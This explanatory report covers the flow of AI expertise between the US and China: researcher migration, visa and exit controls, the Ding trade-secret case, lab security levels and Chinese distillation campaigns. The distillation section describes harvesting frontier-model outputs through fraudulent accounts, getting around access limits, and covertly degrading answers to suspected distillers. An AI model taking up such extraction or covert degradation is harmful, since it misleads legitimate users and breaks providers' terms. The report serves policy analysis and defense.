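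Their report is better evidence that these organisations exist than that they passed on important AI techniques. It relies largely on official plans and on the websites of the groups themselves, which have good reason to exaggerate. The report also acknowledges that much of the system is disorganised and duplicates its own work.

Casual contact probably spreads news about methods better than it spreads the skill to use them. Collins cites work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter suggesting that acquaintances often link groups that otherwise have little contact, because close friends tend to know the same people. A follower can learn from one message that a method works, or that a rival has dropped it, but not how to run a large training job. That would take weeks of working side by side, if the laser builders' experience is any guide. Nobody has measured what passes through these chat groups,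 and a government could hardly do so without reading private messages.

### The China Initiative and its effects

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant and tax forms. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, only about a quarter of which included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several prominent cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

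Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities during the Initiative's last months. They reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left. But later work by Xie and others at Stanford found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and rising Chinese salaries probably account for part of that increase.

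*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 study by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, separates the effects more carefully by comparing researchers of Chinese ethnicity with others over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to do a doctorate in the United States, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Hostility towards China also appears to have lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Scientists in China cited American research less, but the study found no sign that this reduced their productivity.

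These results cover science in general, not AI specifically, and broad political tension that began before the Initiative. The students who went elsewhere were more likely to choose another English-speaking country, which complicates the claim that American hostility simply gives researchers to China. The Initiative's measurable effects fell mostly on science inside the United States, though it may also have prevented some thefts, which this kind of study can't count.

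### Visas and fees

Visa rules affect many more people than prosecutions do. Since 2020, a presidential order has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to the Chinese military. MIT Technology Review (2024) cites reports of border officers questioning Chinese graduate students and sometimes turning them away. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

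In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. Officials later explained that it did not apply to people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as most new graduates of American universities. A frontier lab can easily pay $100,000 for a researcher who earns millions, but a university or a small start-up often can't. The fee therefore mainly keeps people out of the less secretive institutions and does little to stop foreigners from reaching the most valuable secrets.

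The largest American companies depend heavily on foreign workers. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, and that seven of the first eleven researchers it named to its new Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Meanwhile, China introduced the K visa in October 2025 to attract young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without a job offer.

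### Beijing restricts departures

China had long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some senior AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. The article relied on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the ministry in charge responded to requests for comment.

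*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) explains that new rules, in effect since 15 September 2026, let officials stop people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking export or technology-trade rules in a way that could threaten industrial or technological security. Later that month, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. Executives are less likely to take a job abroad if their families have to stay behind.

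It is too early to measure the effects. The controls make it harder for American companies to recruit senior Chinese engineers, and for those engineers to discuss unpublished work with foreigners in person. But the engineers also lose the chance to learn abroad, and both newspapers point out that ambitious people may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the list. Chinese companies are already paying heavily to stop each other from hiring away their staff. Semafor mentions special stock options at ByteDance and a robotics start-up that advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

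### Protecting secrets or losing talent

The classic warning against driving people out is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and revoked his security clearance. He tried to return to China, but the US government held him for five years, reportedly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave. He went on to lead China's missile programme. The secrets he knew may have been out of date by then, but he still trained Chinese engineers and organised their work.

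Of the 100 AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten went to China and 87 stayed in the United States. Keeping out all 100 would have denied American training and experience to the ten who left, but American institutions would also have lost the 87 who stayed, many of whom would presumably have worked in China instead. By this rough comparison, exclusion makes sense only if an average returnee helps China much more than an average researcher who stays helps the United States.

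Most specialists who have studied the question oppose broad exclusion. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours restraint abroad, argues that limits on educational exchange weaken the American talent base more than they harm China. The institute might be expected to take this view, but Hannas and Chang also recommend admitting more people with AI skills, even though they have catalogued Chinese technology transfer in detail and regard it as a serious problem.

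The 2019 sample may understate the danger now. It covers researchers who published, at a time when American laboratories still disclosed many of their best techniques. Someone who leaves a frontier lab today may know a training recipe that no paper describes, so a single departure could matter more than any of those ten did. This is a good reason to restrict what a few hundred people with access to the recipe can do, for instance by paying them to wait a year before joining a competitor, but a much weaker reason to refuse a visa to a student who has never seen it.

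Even the narrower measure can make hiring harder, because researchers like to work where they can move and talk freely, and they will be less willing to join a laboratory that restricts them more than its neighbours do. California law prevents any company there from imposing such restrictions on its own staff. Beijing can impose them on all Chinese companies at once, so an engineer can't avoid them by joining a domestic competitor. The surest way for engineers to avoid them is to leave China before they become well known.

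## Industrial espionage and trade-secret theft

Engineers who change employers may take their skills with them, but not their old employer's files. Under American law, valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential is a trade secret, and stealing it is a crime. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets with a link to China.

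### What there is to steal

A frontier lab has documents describing how it builds and trains its models, code that implements those methods, records of which experiments worked and which failed, and the weights of its finished models. A thief who takes the weights gets the current model, while the documents or records help in developing the next one.

Model weights are easier to guard than written techniques because they are much larger. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 671 gigabytes that the weights of DeepSeek's R1 need. If a company limited the flow of data out of its network so strictly that R1's weights would take a year to leave, the two thousand pages would still leave in less than five minutes. An engineer who has used the training method GRPO can also write down its formula from memory, which nobody could do with R1's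 671 billion weights.

Techniques are also harder to guard than model weights because more people need to know them. A company can let its staff use a model without letting them copy the weights, but engineers cannot improve a training recipe they have not seen. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a technique was stolen. When other laboratories released reasoning models after OpenAI's o1, users could not tell whether those laboratories had found the method themselves.

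The thief may be an insider with authorized access or an outsider who breaks in. An intelligence service can use both, for instance by recruiting an employee. Measures that keep intruders out do little to stop an employee who needs the files for work.

### Google's chips and Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Within weeks of his first uploads, a young Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. One of its documents mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

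Google had taken many of the usual precautions. It limited the documents to employees whose work involved them, logged file transfers and restricted network access for staff travelling in China. In December 2023 it noticed some new uploads and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads, which dated back 19 months, only at the end of that month, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

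The indictment lists seven categories of stolen secrets. Three cover Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines and software Google built around the graphics chips it buys, and two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Prosecutors claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

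Ding mostly took information about how to turn thousands of chips into one supercomputer. None of the seven categories includes a training recipe, training data or a model's weights. The information could be valuable in China, where companies are trying to build their own AI chips and connect them in large numbers, but it would help much less with designing a better model. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

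In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

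In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions. He had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft (Courthouse News). They did have to show what Ding knew or intended when he copied the files. One of their main pieces of evidence, Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came months after the copying. The judge found that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He let the theft convictions stand because there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

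Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*), although his August order had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

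The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that the department accused of financing Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

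### Proven, charged and alleged

Apple has lost AI secrets in a similar way. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on its self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before a planned move to the Chinese carmaker XPeng. A judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

Most of the other proven cases did not involve AI, and the sentences vary widely. The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer, Chenguang Gong, who stole technology for detecting missile launches. Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight secret methods of exploiting software flaws and sold them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker (US Department of State, *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*, 2026) under the same law that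 it later used against Zhisuan.

Many charges never reach a trial. American prosecutors have charged two Chinese nationals, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, over computer intrusions, and the US Treasury accuses Zhou of selling stolen data since at least 2018. A court can't easily test such claims while the accused remain in China. Prosecutors also accused Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, of obtaining DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment, but in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped the economic espionage case after 15 years (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)).

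The best-known intrusion at a frontier lab has not led to any public charges. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Protecting the model weights would not have prevented this theft, because the hacker took informal conversations about techniques.

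In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model's weights. American laboratories also accuse people recruited by their competitors of taking secrets. xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Those secrets would relate more closely to model training than anything in the Ding case, but xAI's claim is only an allegation.

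### What the Stasi's files show

The effect of stolen technology on a whole economy is usually impossible to measure, because neither the thief nor the victim publishes a list of what was stolen. East Germany is an exception. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of the information its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate how much espionage had helped East German industry.

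The database covers 189,725 items that the Stasi received between 1970 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords describing its content. The economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors, leaving out nearly a fifth of the items because no keyword matched a sector. They then compared these flows with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each sector:

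Change in the West–East productivity gap = β × (stolen information received earlier) + effects of research spending and of the initial gap

A negative β means that the gap closed faster, or widened more slowly, in sectors that had received more stolen information. In the 2017 version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms.

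The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway, so the economists looked separately at information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and at sectors where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both approaches gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that the Stasi's information did not explain the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect trends in West German industry.

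The published paper estimates that, without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3% lower. An East German industry that was half as productive as its Western counterpart, for example, would have been only about 43% as productive without the stolen information. The average effect in the 2017 version was much smaller, a few per cent of the ratio, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

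A few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, and the gains were largest in East German sectors whose technology was already close to West Germany's. But sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, probably because stealing had replaced some of their own research. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader."

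The historian Kristie Macrakis is more critical, judging the Stasi's programme a failure in the end because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. East Germany copied a 1960s IBM computer but struggled in the 1980s to make advanced memory chips, which required far more than stolen designs. The Soviet Union had similar trouble turning stolen technology into lasting progress, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). The two views are compatible, since stolen designs can help an industry keep up for years without giving it the means to make the next generation of technology.

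### From East German industry to Chinese AI

The finding about sectors close to the frontier is worrying for American laboratories because Chinese developers already train models with over a trillion parameters and could probably use a stolen training recipe quickly. The importance of a few good items also suggests that one document about a frontier training run might matter more than thousands of pages about ordinary software.

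East Germany relied more on espionage as Western governments tightened restrictions on exports of advanced technology to communist countries. American chip controls put Chinese companies in a similar position, and a compute cap would do the same to every developer. This is a reason to expect more attempted theft under a cap, but it doesn't show how much would succeed.

East Germany had few lawful ways to get Western technology, but Chinese developers can read American papers, download open models and hire people who have worked abroad. Stolen secrets would therefore add less to what they already know. Theft would probably matter most for methods that American companies no longer publish.

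Espionage also may not harm China's own research the way it harmed East Germany's. East Germany's state-owned companies faced little competition, so they could tolerate weaker research. A Chinese AI company that only copied would soon fall behind its domestic competitors, and DeepSeek's publications show that at least some Chinese companies do original work. The timescales differ too, since the Stasi study covers two decades, while a stolen AI recipe that takes a year to put into use is already well out of date.

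### How laboratories defend themselves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a five-level scale for measuring a laboratory's defences. Each level is defined by the attackers that a laboratory at that level should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
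| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommends storing model weights in few places, sharply reducing the number of people who can access them, and limiting how fast data can leave. It judges that the highest level of security is not yet possible and would probably require help from government security agencies. Many of these measures also protect techniques, but those that rely on the weights being large, such as limiting how fast data can leave, do not.

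Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, reporting more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and a limit on the flow of data out of its systems. It said these measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic cited what RAND had concluded about the top level of its security scale and announced research into unconventional ways of improving security. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its safety framework to recommend stronger protection for more dangerous capabilities.

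These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check very little of them. Even a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details private, because they would help an intruder. The Google indictment is unusually informative because it describes both the precautions and how they failed. Google had records of Ding's uploads but did not connect them with a theft until it had another reason to suspect him.

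### What secrecy costs a laboratory

The simplest way to protect a technique is to tell fewer people about it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents". Employees working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Such restrictions slow the work, because someone outside the project who knows why an experiment is failing may never hear about the experiment.

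If anyone at a company with 100 researchers may talk to anyone else, there are 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99/2). Dividing the researchers into five sealed teams of 20 reduces that to 950 (5 × (20 × 19/2)). Most of the lost pairs would never have talked about anything useful, but the company can't know in advance which ones would have. Separate teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments.

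The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, faced the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where senior staff could discuss the whole project. The meetings probably sped up the work, but they also gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, a wider view of the project.

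Nobody has published a good estimate of how much secrecy slows an AI laboratory. Studies of the KGB's archives, which Glitz and Meyersson cite, found that Soviet secrecy imposed wide-ranging burdens, including the work of keeping track of the secrets. A company can avoid some of these burdens by protecting only a few valuable things, such as the current training recipe, and letting its staff talk freely about the rest. But it then has to guess correctly which techniques a rival would most want.

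### Chinese denials and complaints

The Chinese government denies that its AI industry depends on theft. After the sanctions on Zhisuan, the commerce ministry said that China's progress came from long-term basic research and had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also threatened unspecified "necessary measures" in response. A government is unlikely to admit to espionage, so the denial is weak evidence either way, but the court record in the Ding case doesn't contradict it. Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government.

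China also says it is a victim. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre accused American intelligence of breaking into a research institute for advanced materials and a large technology company to steal trade secrets. The centre published technical details the following month, but no independent body has confirmed who was responsible.

The evidence for an earlier American operation is better. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor. According to the documents, the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Der Spiegel reported that the agency had also obtained source code for some products. American officials said they spied for national security and did not pass trade secrets to American companies. Huawei had lost control of its code either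 way, although the distinction matters in trade law.

### Why the known cases say little about the total

Thefts become known only when someone notices them and makes them public, so the most skilful thieves are the least likely to appear in court records. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and the intrusion at OpenAI became public more than a year after it happened. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers, and an intelligence service may do so to keep watching the thief.

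The total therefore depends almost entirely on the share of thefts that become public, which nobody knows. Ten public cases would imply 20 thefts if half of all thefts become public, but 1,000 if only one in a hundred does. Estimates of the financial cost are no more certain. The 2017 version of the Stasi study cites an FBI figure of $19 billion a year for the cost of industrial espionage to the American economy and places it towards the low end of a wide range.

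The evidence can also overstate the threat. Prosecutors and security companies have reasons to stress it, and some accusations fail in court, as the espionage charges against Ding have so far. Even a complete count of thefts would not measure their effect. The Stasi received almost 190,000 items, and a small share of them produced most of the benefit.

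## Distillation from a rival's models

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, which lets it learn from that model without hiring anyone or stealing a file. American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The accusers have reported that these developers collected large numbers of answers, but have published much less evidence of how much the answers helped.

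### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer writes prompts about whatever it wants its own model to do better, such as fixing software bugs, and throws out the teacher's poorer answers. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. The error on each token is:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote)

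If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. When it reaches 0.5, the loss is 0.7. After training on enough of the teacher's answers, the student responds to similar questions much as the teacher would.

Distillation used to mean something narrower. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student model to match all the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to possible answers, which carry more information than its final answer alone. Someone who buys access to a rival's model usually gets only the text, so *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the American researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats "training on synthetic data" as the better description of today's practice.

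Distillation can use a small amount of a rival model's output. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their November 2024 paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

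A teacher model can do more than supply answers to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers who use a rival's model to clean their training data or to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after being translated into another programming language.

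### Results cross more easily than methods

Distillation mainly spreads the results of a technique. A student model can pick up the teacher's behaviour, worked solutions and judgements of quality, but its developer doesn't get the teacher's architecture, training code or the method that gave it its abilities. If a Chinese company trains on Claude's solutions to programming problems, its model will get better at programming, but its engineers won't know how Anthropic taught Claude to program.

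A follower often needs only the leader's result. A company that only wants to match an existing model at coding can train on that model's answers and skip the experiments that the leader needed. It also needs fewer chips of its own, because the leader's machines produce the answers. That saving would matter under a compute cap that counted only the follower's own computing.

Distillation stops working as a substitute when the follower wants to overtake the leader or when the leader releases a better model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Grading is a partial exception, because a student model that finds its own solutions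 and uses the teacher only to grade them may end up better than the teacher at some tasks.

Some techniques may also cross because engineers use the rival's model as an assistant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and to research model architectures, and that SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Such help is more like hiring an engineer than copying answers, though the model presumably draws mostly on public knowledge.

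### The accusations so far

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. It said it had seen some evidence but did not publish it. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper later that year, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text.

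More detailed claims followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but named no company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

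In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". It promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's September report gave a much higher figure for a longer period and accused several other companies as well.

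| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
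| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and lobbies for chip controls on China. Anthropic says it identified those companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Even SCSP, an American think tank that is worried about the practice, points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts.

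The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival learned. By Anthropic's account, most of Zhipu's requests over ten days in June were meant to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training, but it is unclear how many.

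The strongest official accusation also came in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

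### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry denied the September allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the American campaign as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests.

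At least one recent example supports the counter-claim. The American start-up Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Hugging Face's staff had done something similar with R1's solutions. Two cases don't show that the practice is extensive, and both companies used open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western laboratories may lawfully learn from such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of theirs.

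The American complaint is therefore mainly about permission. Distillation is legal in itself, and American laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Breaking a company's terms of service is for the company to pursue, but CNAS thinks using false credentials to get access may be fraud under American law. Tom's Hardware points out that the accusers also trained their own models partly on pirated books and web pages taken without permission.

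### Core strategy or useful shortcut?

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. CNAS similarly argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep doing it if it weren't worthwhile. This is persuasive evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but the cost is low, so companies would continue even if the benefit were quite modest.

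The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But one of them, GPT-5, came out seven months after R1, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, or they may have intelligence they can't publish, but the list as printed can't explain how the original R1 became so good.

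The volumes need similar care. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI puts the whole set of examples used to fine-tune R1 at 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even a third of the harvest would be larger "by orders of magnitude", when it would actually be about 8 to 21 times as large. And the companies did not take equal shares:

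DeepSeek: 150,000 exchanges, about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens

MiniMax: 13 million exchanges, about 120 to 325 billion tokens

If all the exchanges were of similar length, these figures mean that MiniMax had far more material than it would need to fine-tune a model like R1, while DeepSeek had less than R1 used. DeepSeek's alleged traffic in July 2026 was about 80 times larger, so distillation may now matter much more to it than before.

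The best technical argument that distillation plays a smaller role is in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself distils other models. He argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in ability. He also suspects that Chinese companies could get similar data from Chinese experts, but prefer distillation because paying and managing people is slow and expensive.

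But a first push can be worth a lot. Under the training method GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If it tries each problem eight times, the chance of at least one success depends on how often it succeeds per attempt:

1% of attempts succeed: 1 − 0.99⁸, about 8%

20% of attempts succeed: 1 − 0.8⁸, about 83%

A few thousand good solutions from a teacher could move a model from the first line to the second, giving reinforcement learning ten times as many problems to learn from. A rival's model can also help during reinforcement learning by grading the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. The essay is probably right about where most of the improvement happens, but whether a company could do without the distilled data depends on how soon it could get an equally good start elsewhere. CNAS thinks China's industry for expert-written training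 data is still underdeveloped, and Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, denies in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) that China has any advantage in data for frontier models.

Benchmark scores can't settle whether distillation narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. SCSP's chart of a capability index shows the Chinese lag shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the campaigns described in the advisory, so the timing gives little reason to think they caused it. But the values are approximate, and nobody knows when the collection actually began. CNAS adds that Chinese models do best on science and coding tests, which is equally consistent with distillation and with companies choosing to work on profitable skills.

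To measure how much distillation helps, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars that frontier-scale runs would cost. Smaller experiments would at least show how the benefit changes with the size of the student model and the amount of reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese companies could answer the question from their own records but have little reason to publish the answer.

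### Attempts to close the channel

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It can require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it tries to trace groups of accounts back to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic also hides the reasoning its model writes before answering, which is what distillers want most, and shows only a summary. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on how customers can edit conversations that contain this reasoning. The company concedes that such editing has legitimate uses, so some honest developers have had to change their software.

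The three agencies also recommend a more aggressive measure, altering the answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* explains that a provider could give suspected distillers shallower reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. A customer suspected by mistake would have no way of knowing. Anthropic ran into this problem when it released Fable 5, planning to silently weaken the model's help with building frontier models. A furious reaction led it to drop the secrecy within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and users who trigger the safeguard can now see that a weaker model is answering.

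No company can see a whole campaign when the requests go to several providers. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, but Amazon's cloud service promises its customers that it won't show their prompts to the companies whose models it hosts. American firms also worry about antitrust law and a statute that protects stored communications. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange account details and hashes, which identify a prompt without revealing its text.

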